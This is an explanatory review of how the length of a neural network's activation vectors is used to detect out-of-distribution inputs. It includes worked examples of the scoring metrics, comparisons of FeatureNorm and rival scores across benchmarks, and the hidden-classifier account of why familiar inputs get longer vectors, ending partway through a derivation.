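# Activation norms as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, and massive activations in language models

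## Hidden activations, unfamiliar inputs and how a detector is scored

The activation norm of a neural network layer is the length of the vector of numbers that the layer produces for a given input. Networks trained to sort inputs into classes tend to produce longer vectors for inputs like their training data than for unfamiliar ones. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this pattern in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. An unusually short vector can therefore serve as a warning, since it suggests that the training did not cover the input.

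Language models also have a few activations, which researchers call massive activations, that are thousands of times larger than the typical value and stay nearly the same from one text to the next. They depend mostly on the position and type of a token (a word or piece of a word), so they are a separate phenomenon from the norm that varies with familiarity.

### From an input to a probability

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. An activation function then transforms the result. A common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. For a whole layer, the formula is a = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming vector, W is the table of weights, b is the list of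 biases and a is the vector of hidden activations. Training adjusts W and b over many examples until the network's answers fit the labels.

Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the layer has three units. The unit with weights (1, 1) and bias 0 has activation 3. The unit with weights (−1, 1) and bias 0 computes −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The unit with weights (2, 1) and bias −1 has activation 4. The layer's activation vector is (3, 0, 4).

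A classifier stacks many such layers and ends with one that has no ReLU and one unit per class. The outputs of this last layer are raw scores called logits. If the weights for "cat" are (1, 0, 0.5), the weights for "dog" are (1, 0, 0) and the biases are zero, the vector (3, 0, 4) gives logits of 5 and 3. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here "cat" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), about 0.88, and "dog" gets about 0.12.

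Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to both would leave the probabilities unchanged. Doubling the activation vector from (3, 0, 4) to (6, 0, 8) keeps its direction the same but doubles the logits to 10 and 6, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.98.

### Three measures of size

Papers often call a layer's activations its features, and the length of the activation vector the feature norm. The l1 norm adds up the absolute values, which gives 7 for (3, 0, 4). The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives √(9 + 16) = 5 for the same vector. The l0 measure counts the nonzero entries, and this vector has 2.

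The choice of norm matters most when a few units dominate. The vectors (7, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4) have the same l1 norm, but their l2 norms are 7 and 5, and their l0 values are 1 and 2. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) compared norms of gradients, which record how much a small change in each weight would alter a quantity computed from the network's output. The l1 norm separated familiar from unfamiliar images best, and a norm that keeps only the largest entry did worst. They attribute this to higher-order norms giving too much influence to large entries. That explanation is plausible for activations too, but they compared only gradients.

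### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same kind of data as the training set, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" and which receives a picture of an airplane. New photographs of cats and dogs are ID. The airplane picture is OOD, and neither label can be right for it.

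For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable IMDB film reviews. They used other IMDB reviews as ID inputs and product reviews as OOD inputs. Product reviews can also be favourable or unfavourable, so the classifier can sometimes label an OOD input correctly. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from their work.

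Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which describes the set of standard tests they maintain. A distribution Q is OOD relative to a reference distribution P if, for any share below 100%, some region of inputs and labels holds more than that share of Q's probability but a vanishingly small amount of P's. Whether data is OOD therefore depends on the choice of P. A photograph of a car is OOD relative to a collection of labelled animals but would be ID relative to a collection of vehicles.

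Researchers often distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class outside the training labels, as the airplane does. In a covariate shift, the class stays the same but its appearance changes. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier should still recognise it.

The other distinction is between near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, the near-OOD tests contain other everyday objects, and the far-OOD tests include handwritten digits and textures. ImageNet is a larger collection with a thousand classes, and Zhang and colleagues found similarity in meaning too ambiguous for sorting its test sets. They grouped the sets by how difficult they were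 for existing detectors, so "near" on ImageNet partly means "hard to detect".

The training text is a poor reference for a model trained on much of the web, because most subjects and styles of writing occur somewhere in it. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, instead count a request as ID if it falls within the job that a provider has assigned to the model, whatever the training text contained. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a training set small and clean enough for its contents to be known. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, character by character, on simple stories written by GPT-4, in which they expected no typing errors. A misspelt word is therefore OOD for that network almost by construction.

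The same group also put typing errors into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With errors in 5% of the words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The errors made the questions harder for the model, but may not have put them outside its training data, since web text is full of typing errors. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even very large models are limited by their training data, and rare cases can still lead them to give confident wrong answers.

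### A score, a threshold and two ways to grade them

A detector consists of a score S(x), which assigns a number to each input x, and a threshold τ. By convention, familiar inputs should score higher, so the detector accepts x as ID when S(x) is at least τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets τ in the usual way, so that the detector accepts a high share of ID data, typically 95%. Setting τ this way requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

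AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose the score is the activation norm, and three ID inputs have norms of 9, 7 and 4 while three OOD inputs have norms of 5, 3 and 2. The ID inputs at 9 and 7 each score higher than all three OOD inputs, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The ID input at 4 scores higher than the OOD inputs at 3 and 2 but lower than the one at 5, which gives two more. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs higher.

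The curve in the name plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves down through the scores. The area under it is again 8/9.

| Threshold | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, uses one row of such a table. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe it as the probability that an OOD input passes for ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better. With only three ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold must drop to 4. The OOD input at 5 then passes, and FPR95 is one in three. Without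 the ID input at 4, the threshold could stay at 7 and no OOD input would pass.

Zhang and colleagues reverse the convention and treat OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, so their FPR95 figures can't be compared directly with those of Liang and colleagues. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. When ten of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about 50 false alarms, even if the detector catches all ten.

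### Rival scores

The norm competes with several other scores that also work on an already trained classifier:

- Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability of the top-ranked class (0.88 in the cat and dog example).
- Maximum logit, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, is the largest logit before softmax (5 in the example).
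- The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit (5.13 in the example), with the sign chosen so that familiar inputs score higher.
- The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, uses the distance from an input's activation vector to the closest class average, adjusted for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction.
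- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues uses the distance to the k-th closest stored training vector, after scaling every vector to length 1.

Because that scaling discards the norm, the nearest-neighbour score depends only on the direction of the activation vector. The norm measures only the vector's length, so in principle each could detect inputs that the other misses.

A score can rank inputs well even if it is useless as a measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%. But the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. Maximum softmax probability works less well when many classes look alike, because a familiar photograph can have its probability spread over several similar labels and so appear unfamiliar. The largest logit is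 not split in this way. Using it instead raised the average AUROC over five test sets from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, though the two scores were almost level on CIFAR-10.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had nearly the same top softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over the full set of house numbers, using the energy score instead of softmax improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore make either method look better.

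Results also vary with the network and the data. Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.1% with the full version of their Mahalanobis method when separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. When Huang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a large ImageNet classifier, it averaged 62.0% over four test sets and fell below chance on one of them.

Li and colleagues object to the whole family of scores because each one measures how a trained network reacts to an input, not where the input came from. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The classifier had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. The activation vectors for the two animals overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 0.537.

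### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens and turns each one into a vector. A stack of layers then updates this vector, called the token's residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, usually only earlier ones. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, with weights and an activation function like those described above. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, which makes it the main route for information through the model, as Suresh and colleagues describe it.

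A text therefore has one activation vector per token at every layer, so getting a single score for the text requires picking one token or combining several. Shaheen and Mendelson extract features from the residual stream and average them over all tokens, because the last token alone gave a less stable signal.

Many transformers also rescale their vectors, commonly with a step called RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For (3, 0, 4), the mean of the squares is 25/3 and its root is about 2.89, so the division gives (1.04, 0, 1.39). The vector (6, 0, 8) gives the same result, because the division removes length and keeps direction. One enormous entry also shrinks all the others. In (3, 0, 4, 3000), the root mean square is about 1,500, so the division reduces the 3 to 0.002.

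In the pre-norm design, each attention or feed-forward block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the unnormalised original. The l2 norm of the residual stream can therefore differ between tokens and grow across layers. Immediately after the division in RMSNorm, all non-zero vectors of the same dimension have practically the same l2 norm, so the norm at that point cannot be used to distinguish inputs.

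For each token, attention computes a weight for every token the model can draw on. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1, even when no other token is relevant. In many models, a large part of the weight goes to one token, usually the first in the text, whatever that token means. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

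## The norm as a detection score and how well it separates inputs

For an input x, a chosen layer of a trained network produces an activation vector a(x). The norm score is S(x) = ‖a(x)‖, and it relies on the claim that ID inputs tend to have larger norms than OOD inputs. This claim is about groups of inputs, so a single OOD input with a large norm does not refute it. It holds for a particular network, layer and OOD set if the AUROC is above 50%, though a useful detector needs a much higher AUROC. Many studies use the penultimate layer, whose activations feed directly into the logits.

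### Early evidence from faces and handwriting

The idea goes back to face recognition. A face recognition network turns each photograph into a vector, and two photographs probably show the same person if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016) ranked 24,502 images by the l2 norm, or length, of their vectors. The 129 images with the shortest vectors had extreme views, blur, distortion, heavy occlusion or no identifiable face. Samples from the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles looked progressively better, although the researchers judged this by eye.

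Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, linked the norm to accuracy by sorting sets of images, each showing one person, into three bands by norm (below 90, 90 to 150, and above 150). Verification was least accurate when both sets came from the lowest band and most accurate when both came from the highest. Their explanation is that training can reduce the loss by lengthening the vectors of easy images, since a longer vector in the right direction gives a higher probability, while rare, difficult images have little influence on the total loss. They considered this a defect and forced all vectors to the same length during training.

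*AdaFace* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the norm and an automatic measure of image quality, and uses the norm as a stand-in for quality during training. According to *FunFace* (2026), the norm rises with an image's usefulness for recognition among poor images, but falls as usefulness increases among better ones. The norm may therefore work better for detecting bad photographs than for ranking good ones. Quality also differs from familiarity, since a blurred photograph of a known person is still ID.

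In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. They gave its penultimate layer only two units so that they could plot each activation vector as a point on a plane. The vectors for the Devanagari characters were often shorter than those for digits. After ordinary training, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for inputs from unknown classes, with standard deviations of 27.5 and 18.5. The two groups still overlap. A digit 1.5 standard deviations below its average and an unknown input 1.2 above its own would both have a length of about 54.

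### Reading the norm from a finished network

In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a detector that needs no retraining. They worked with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. A group of layers, or block, outputs a stack of channels called a feature map. To compute their score, FeatureNorm, they set negative entries in the feature map to zero, take the l2 norm of each channel and average these norms.

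Suppose a feature map has two channels, each a grid of four numbers. The first holds 3, 0, 0 and 4, so its norm is 5. The second holds 1, −2, 0 and 0, and its norm is 1 after the negative value is set to zero. FeatureNorm is the average of the two norms, 3. The l2 norm of the whole map would be √26, or about 5.1, nearly all of it from the first channel. Averaging over channels reduces the influence of a single strong channel.

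The choice of block matters a great deal. In a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer design) trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block, and their norms there overlapped with those of ID images. The block just before it separated the two groups much better. Choosing a block by testing it on OOD images would defeat the purpose, because those images are unknown in advance. Yu and colleagues instead made artificial ones from the training set:

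1. Cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the nine pieces, which destroys the object but keeps its colours and textures.
2. For every block, divide the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of its shuffled version.
3. Average this ratio, called NormRatio, over the training images and select the block with the highest average.
4. Use FeatureNorm at that block as the score.

For each of the three CIFAR-10 designs, the procedure selected the same block in all five training runs. When Yu and colleagues compared blocks on real OOD images, the block with the highest NormRatio also gave the best detection. The table shows averages over six OOD sets for the CIFAR-10 networks and four OOD sets for the ImageNet networks, with the energy score for comparison.

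| Training set | Network | Selected block | AUROC, FeatureNorm | AUROC, energy | FPR95, FeatureNorm | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | second to last | 94.4% | 94.1% | 25.7% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet28 | second to last | 97.3% | 92.0% | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | third to last | 91.2% | 91.7% | 39.3% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | second to last | 91.6% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 58.4% |
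| ImageNet | VGG16 | last | 94.1% | 88.1% | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | last | 90.3% | 87.5% | 35.6% | 61.6% |

Both scores come from the same networks and images, except on ResNet50, where Yu and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper. FeatureNorm does better than energy in five of the six comparisons on AUROC and in all six on FPR95. On ResNet50, however, a method called ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score, beat both with an AUROC of 93.0%.

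Results also vary widely between the OOD sets that make up the averages. With ResNet18, FeatureNorm had an AUROC of 99.96% on cropped pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 84.6% on Places, another collection of scenes, where energy reached 90.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to visual complexity. Simple images, such as house numbers, produce weak responses in most blocks. Detailed scenes strongly activate the early filters, which respond to edges, and a shallow network has few later blocks where that response can weaken.

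The order of layers within a block also affects how well the norm separates inputs. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from the training data. ResNet18 applies it after each convolution, while WideResNet28 applies it before. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt ResNet18 with WideResNet28's order, its AUROC rose from 94.4% to 95.9% on average and from 84.6% to 90.8% on Places. Since only the order changed, this is good evidence that the norm's usefulness depends partly on architecture, not just on how unfamiliar the input is.

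In another experiment, they rescaled the last activation vector to have the selected block's norm and recomputed the older scores. For ResNet18, this improved the energy score's result from 94.1% to 96.7%, which was also better than FeatureNorm alone. The earlier block's norm evidently carried information that the original logits lacked. For WideResNet28, the same change brought the energy score's result only to 94.9%, well below FeatureNorm's 97.3%.

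None of these six CIFAR-10 tests used CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD set, which has similar small photographs in a hundred other classes. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2024) lists an AUROC for FeatureNorm of 74.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.8% on house numbers. The strong averages therefore mostly measure how well the norm detects OOD images that look quite different from the training set.

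*Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) uses an even simpler quantity, the average activation in the penultimate layer. ReLU has already removed the negative values, so this average is the l1 norm divided by the number of units. For (3, 0, 4), it is 7/3. On an ImageNet ResNet50, it reached an average AUROC of 87.1% by itself, compared with 86.2% for energy and 91.6% for FeatureNorm on the same four OOD sets.

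The paper's full method multiplies the energy score by 1 + Z, where Z is the average activation, and also applies ReAct. Adding the 1 + Z factor raised AUROC from 93.0% to 95.7%. The factor differs by only about 8% between ImageNet and iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. By the paper's estimates, the activations sum to about 862 for ImageNet and 644 for iNaturalist. Averaged over ResNet50's 2,048 units, these sums make 1 + Z about 1.42 and 1.31. The difference is approximate because the ImageNet sum comes from the training images, while the iNaturalist sum comes from a fitted curve with an assumed skew.

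Guan and colleagues also report that their method beats FeatureNorm on MobileNet, but the comparison mixes two versions of the network. They tested their method on MobileNet-v2, while their FeatureNorm figures are identical to those Yu and colleagues obtained with MobileNetV3. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, adding the average to ReAct improved AUROC from 92.3% to 93.2% but worsened FPR95 from 31.7% to 33.2%.

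### Training the norm to be informative

A designer can also train a network so that vector length is informative. Dhamija and colleagues did this by adding background examples, which belong to none of the classes, to the training data. Their first loss, Entropic Open-Set, is lowest on these examples when all classes get equal probability. If the last layer has no biases, a zero vector makes every logit zero and every probability equal. Short vectors are therefore one way to keep the loss low, but a long vector at right angles to all the class weights gives the same equal probabilities.

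Their second loss, Objectosphere, closes this gap by adding a penalty based directly on vector length. For an activation vector F, the penalty is λ‖F‖² for each background example and λ·max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for each example from a known class, where ξ is a chosen minimum length and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero only when background vectors are zero and known-class vectors are at least ξ long. With this loss, the average length in the digit experiment was 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for unknown inputs.

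Dhamija and colleagues tested detection by fixing the share of unknown inputs that a network wrongly accepts, then measuring the share of known inputs that it both accepts and classifies correctly. At a false acceptance rate of 1% on Devanagari, the second share was 7.8% for the ordinary network, 75.3% for a network with an extra "background" class, and 96.6% for Objectosphere. The fair comparison is between the last two, because both were trained on the same background examples and the ordinary network had none.

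The advantage was smaller on photographs. This experiment used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with half of the CIFAR-100 category groups as background and the other half kept for testing. At the same 1% rate, the background class gave 34.3% and Objectosphere 36.0%. Multiplying the softmax probability by the vector's length raised the Objectosphere result to 43.3%. The trained network was the same, so the increase came from adding length to the score. The choice of background also mattered, since training the digit network with handwritten letters prepared it for CIFAR photographs, but training it with photographs did not prepare it for letters. A model trained this way learns to give short vectors to inputs that resemble its background examples, and the inputs it later receives may not resemble them.

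Haas and colleagues use no background examples. With a two-line code change, they divide the penultimate-layer vector by its l2 norm during training, so the classifier receives only the vector's direction. At test time, they use the vector's length before the division as the score.

Haas and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to destroy the information in length. Long training can lead to neural collapse, in which the vectors for each class gather around a single point and the points for all classes end up equally far from their common centre. When normalisation makes the classifier ignore length, training no longer pushes the lengths to be equal. The gradient with respect to the vector is then at right angles to the vector, so a small step along it makes the vector slightly longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 0.4 sideways has a new length of √9.16, or about 3.03.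 When Haas and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by final norm, the images with the longest vectors had also changed the most during training. This pattern did not appear without the normalisation. These results support their account but do not establish the cause, which they leave to future work.

All figures are AUROCs with the norm as the score. The paper's ResNet18, trained for 60 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, scored 97.4% against house numbers and 88.7% against CIFAR-100, compared with 77.8% and 81.0% for the ordinary ResNet18. That comparison mixes training lengths, because the paper lists the same results for the ordinary network beside both its 60-pass and 350-pass versions, and its plots use an ordinary network trained for 350 passes. The table therefore uses the 350-pass version for the first two rows.

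| Training set | Network | OOD set | Ordinary training | Normalised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | house numbers | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | compact transformer | house numbers | 62.2% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | compact transformer | CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 89.7% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet18 | house numbers | 50.5% | 95.6% |
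| German traffic signs | ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 93.6% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | house numbers | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Normalisation improves detection in seven of the eight rows, often by a lot. Without it, the traffic-sign network's norm was no better than guessing, even on pictures that look nothing like traffic signs. In the last row, which pairs TinyImageNet with CIFAR-100, normalisation did not improve detection, and it reduced the network's classification accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, contains many kinds of everyday object, and CIFAR-100 photographs resemble them closely.

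Haas and colleagues' table comparing rival methods is less informative, because it combines figures from different papers, network sizes and training schedules. Even two results for ResNet18 can be hard to compare. With house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, Yu and colleagues reported 98.7% for an ordinary ResNet18, while Haas and colleagues found 77.8%. The two groups used different layers, formulas for the norm and training recipes, and nobody has determined which of these differences explains the gap.

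A comparison within the normalised network is more informative. After Haas and colleagues scaled the activation vectors down to keep softmax from saturating, the maximum softmax probability scored 96.8% on house numbers and 88.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.4% and 88.7% for the norm. They tuned the scaling on test data, which favours softmax slightly, but the two scores evidently contain much the same information.

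In *BootOOD* (2025), Wang, Qin and colleagues make use of neural collapse. They first train a classifier until its ID vectors have similar lengths, then create artificial OOD vectors by mixing the vectors of two images from different classes. Mixing produces shorter vectors. With three classes, for example, the class averages lie 120 degrees apart around their common centre, and the point halfway between two of them is half as far from that centre as they are. A small additional network, the radius head, learns to sort the artificial vectors into shells inside the usual ID distance from the centre. Another part of the loss pushes each vector towards the distance of its assigned shell.

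Wang and colleagues discard the radius head after training and detect unfamiliar inputs with one of five standard scores computed from the main network. On near-OOD images, the norm was the best of the five for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.4% against 89.2% for maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC was 43.1% for CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing, and 74.8% for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where maximum softmax probability reached 84.2%. The method's main results therefore use the entropy of the probabilities for CIFAR-100 and maximum softmax probability for ImageNet.

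The CIFAR-100 result is puzzling because a plot in the same paper shows mostly larger norms for ID images than for OOD images. Still, removing the radius training reduced AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, so shaping the norms during training seems to improve the network's representation even where the norm is a poor score.

### Standing on 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

Recent comparisons are less favourable to the plain norm than the results of Yu and colleagues. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes FeatureNorm among its baselines. With a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm scored 93.1% and energy 93.2%. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, FeatureNorm averaged 80.1% and energy 83.6%, although FeatureNorm had the better FPR95, 59.6% against 69.4%. Its results ranged from 98.2% on cropped LSUN scenes to 61.0% on Places. It was almost useless on resized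 LSUN scenes, where it accepted 97% of the OOD images at the usual threshold.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FeatureNorm averaged 83.8%, energy 88.2% and ReAct 90.5%. Yu and colleagues reported 91.6% for ResNet50, but they used a different training set, so the results do not contradict each other. The comparison's WideResNet28 averages for CIFAR-10 match those of Yu and colleagues to the second decimal, which suggests that the earlier numbers were reused, so the comparison is not a full replication.

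*Local Background Features Matter* also uses norms during training and another score for detection. The method finds image regions that the classifier cannot assign to the correct class, treats them as stand-ins for OOD inputs and penalises their vectors for exceeding a set length. Detection uses energy with ReAct, and the method averaged 92.3% for the CIFAR-100 network and 94.0% for the ImageNet subset.

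The newest benchmarks leave out the plain activation norm. *TriScore* (2026), for example, compares 15 scores for already trained networks without including it. One of the 15, the gradient norm of Huang and colleagues, does contain the activation norm as a factor, because the gradient for a last-layer weight is the activation entering that weight multiplied by an error term.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* on an unusually difficult OOD set of 655 images. The images come from ImageNet's own validation set, but their original labels were wrong and their true subjects fall outside the thousand classes. The best pairing of an ImageNet classifier with one of these scores accepted 64.4% of them as ID. For six of the eight classifiers, the best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales every activation vector to length 1, which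 discards the norm. Neither benchmark tested the plain norm, so its exact rank is unknown.

The scaled version comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which tested it on 44 ImageNet networks. Removing length lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by an average of 9.6 points on near-OOD images. This alone does not prove that the norm is uninformative, since length might interfere with the Mahalanobis calculation for other reasons. But Müller and Hein also plotted the norms for a range of networks. Natural OOD photographs often had larger norms than ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise tended to have smaller ones. They conclude that methods relying on the norm, such as Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm, may need special training. On an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier, a detector that flags short vectors could catch the noise but still rank many unfamiliar photographs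 as more familiar than the ID images.

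## The norm as the confidence of a classifier inside the network

Researchers disagree about why training gives familiar inputs longer activation vectors. An older explanation starts from cross-entropy, the loss that classifier training usually minimises, but Park and colleagues consider this explanation too narrow. They argue that the l1 norm of a hidden layer is the top logit of a second classifier implicit in the network's weights, so a short vector indicates that this second classifier has low confidence.

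### Cross-entropy and long vectors

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In the earlier cat and dog example, the vector (3, 0, 4) gives logits of 5 and 3. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the vector cuts it to 0.018. If the picture shows a dog, the loss is 2.127, and doubling the vector raises it to 4.018. Training therefore favours long vectors for images the network classifies correctly and short ones for images it gets wrong.

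In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) followed this process in a convolutional network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from known and unknown classes began with vectors of similar average length, but the known-class vectors lengthened much more during training. In one version, the penultimate layer had only two units, so the network could lower the scores of all the wrong classes for an image it was uncertain about only by shortening the image's vector. The same pattern appeared with 128 units, although the network could then lower those scores in other ways. They infer that a well-trained network treats images from new classes like training images it is uncertain about, and gives them short vectors too.

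Yu and colleagues also hold that training with cross-entropy increases the length of the vector that feeds the logits. But they caution that inputs unlike anything in the training set can also activate a network's filters strongly, because unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can fool it.

Park and colleagues argue against the cross-entropy explanation using a network trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The norms fell overall, but the gap between ID and OOD inputs stayed clear, so growth in the ID norms can't be what creates the gap.

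This refutes the simple claim that training increases the norms of in-distribution inputs, but it is compatible with much of the older argument. Cross-entropy could still give inputs the network classifies confidently larger norms than uncertain ones, while weight decay shrinks all the norms. Vaze and colleagues also used mild weight decay, but the known-class norms in their network still grew.

The design of Park and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks is a better reason to look further. These networks compute an embedding from the last hidden layer and divide it by its length before computing the logits. Ignoring biases, doubling the hidden vector therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so cross-entropy does not directly reward length. The norm of the hidden vector still separated ID from OOD images. Cross-entropy also did not directly reward length in the networks that Haas and colleagues normalised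 during training, and the norms in those networks were unusually informative.

### From the logits to the l1 norm

The proof by Park and colleagues begins with a simple network of stacked layers without biases. For any one input, ReLU leaves some units active and switches the others off, so everything after a hidden layer acts on that input like a single table of weights. The table multiplies out the connections that remain once the inactive units are gone. The final logits are

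ψ(x) = C(x) a(x),

where a(x) is the hidden layer's activation vector and C(x) has one row of weights per class.

In the cat and dog network, the input (2, 1) turns on the first and third units, which have weights (1, 1) and (2, 1). The cat logit adds the first unit to half of the third, so the cat row for the input layer is (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2, 1.5). Multiplying this row by the input gives 5.5. The third unit's bias contributes −0.5, so the logit is 5, as before. An input that left the third unit off would have the cat row (1, 1). C therefore changes with the input, except at the last hidden layer, where it is the fixed weights of the logit layer. Biases add a separate term to the logits, but the argument still holds as long as the classification does not depend mostly on that term.

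The next move is to keep only the signs of C. Every positive entry becomes 1 and every other entry becomes −1. Multiplying the resulting table by the activations gives a new set of logits, which belong to what Park and colleagues call the hidden classifier. At the last hidden layer of the example, the cat weights (1, 0, 0.5) become (1, −1, 1) and the dog weights (1, 0, 0) become (1, −1, −1). For the activations (3, 0, 4), the hidden logits are

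- cat: 3 − 0 + 4 = 7
- dog: 3 − 0 − 4 = −1

The hidden classifier also chooses "cat", and its top logit of 7 is exactly the l1 norm of (3, 0, 4).

The two numbers agree because the signs in the cat row match the activation pattern, with 1 for each active unit and −1 for each inactive one. The sum therefore adds the values of the active units, which gives the l1 norm. Park and colleagues assume that successful training turns the activation vector towards the correct class's row until all the signs agree, and more than 90 degrees away from the sign rows of the other classes. Under these assumptions, they prove that the hidden classifier gives the correct answer and that its top logit equals the norm.

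This assumption is demanding because the proof requires agreement at every unit in the layer, often hundreds of them, for every labelled example. Ordinary classification requires only that the correct logit be the largest. A related account also relies on how inputs align with learned weights, but does not require the signs to match exactly.

When the match is imperfect, the proof limits the error. If b is the row of signs for some class and ψ̄ is that class's hidden logit, then

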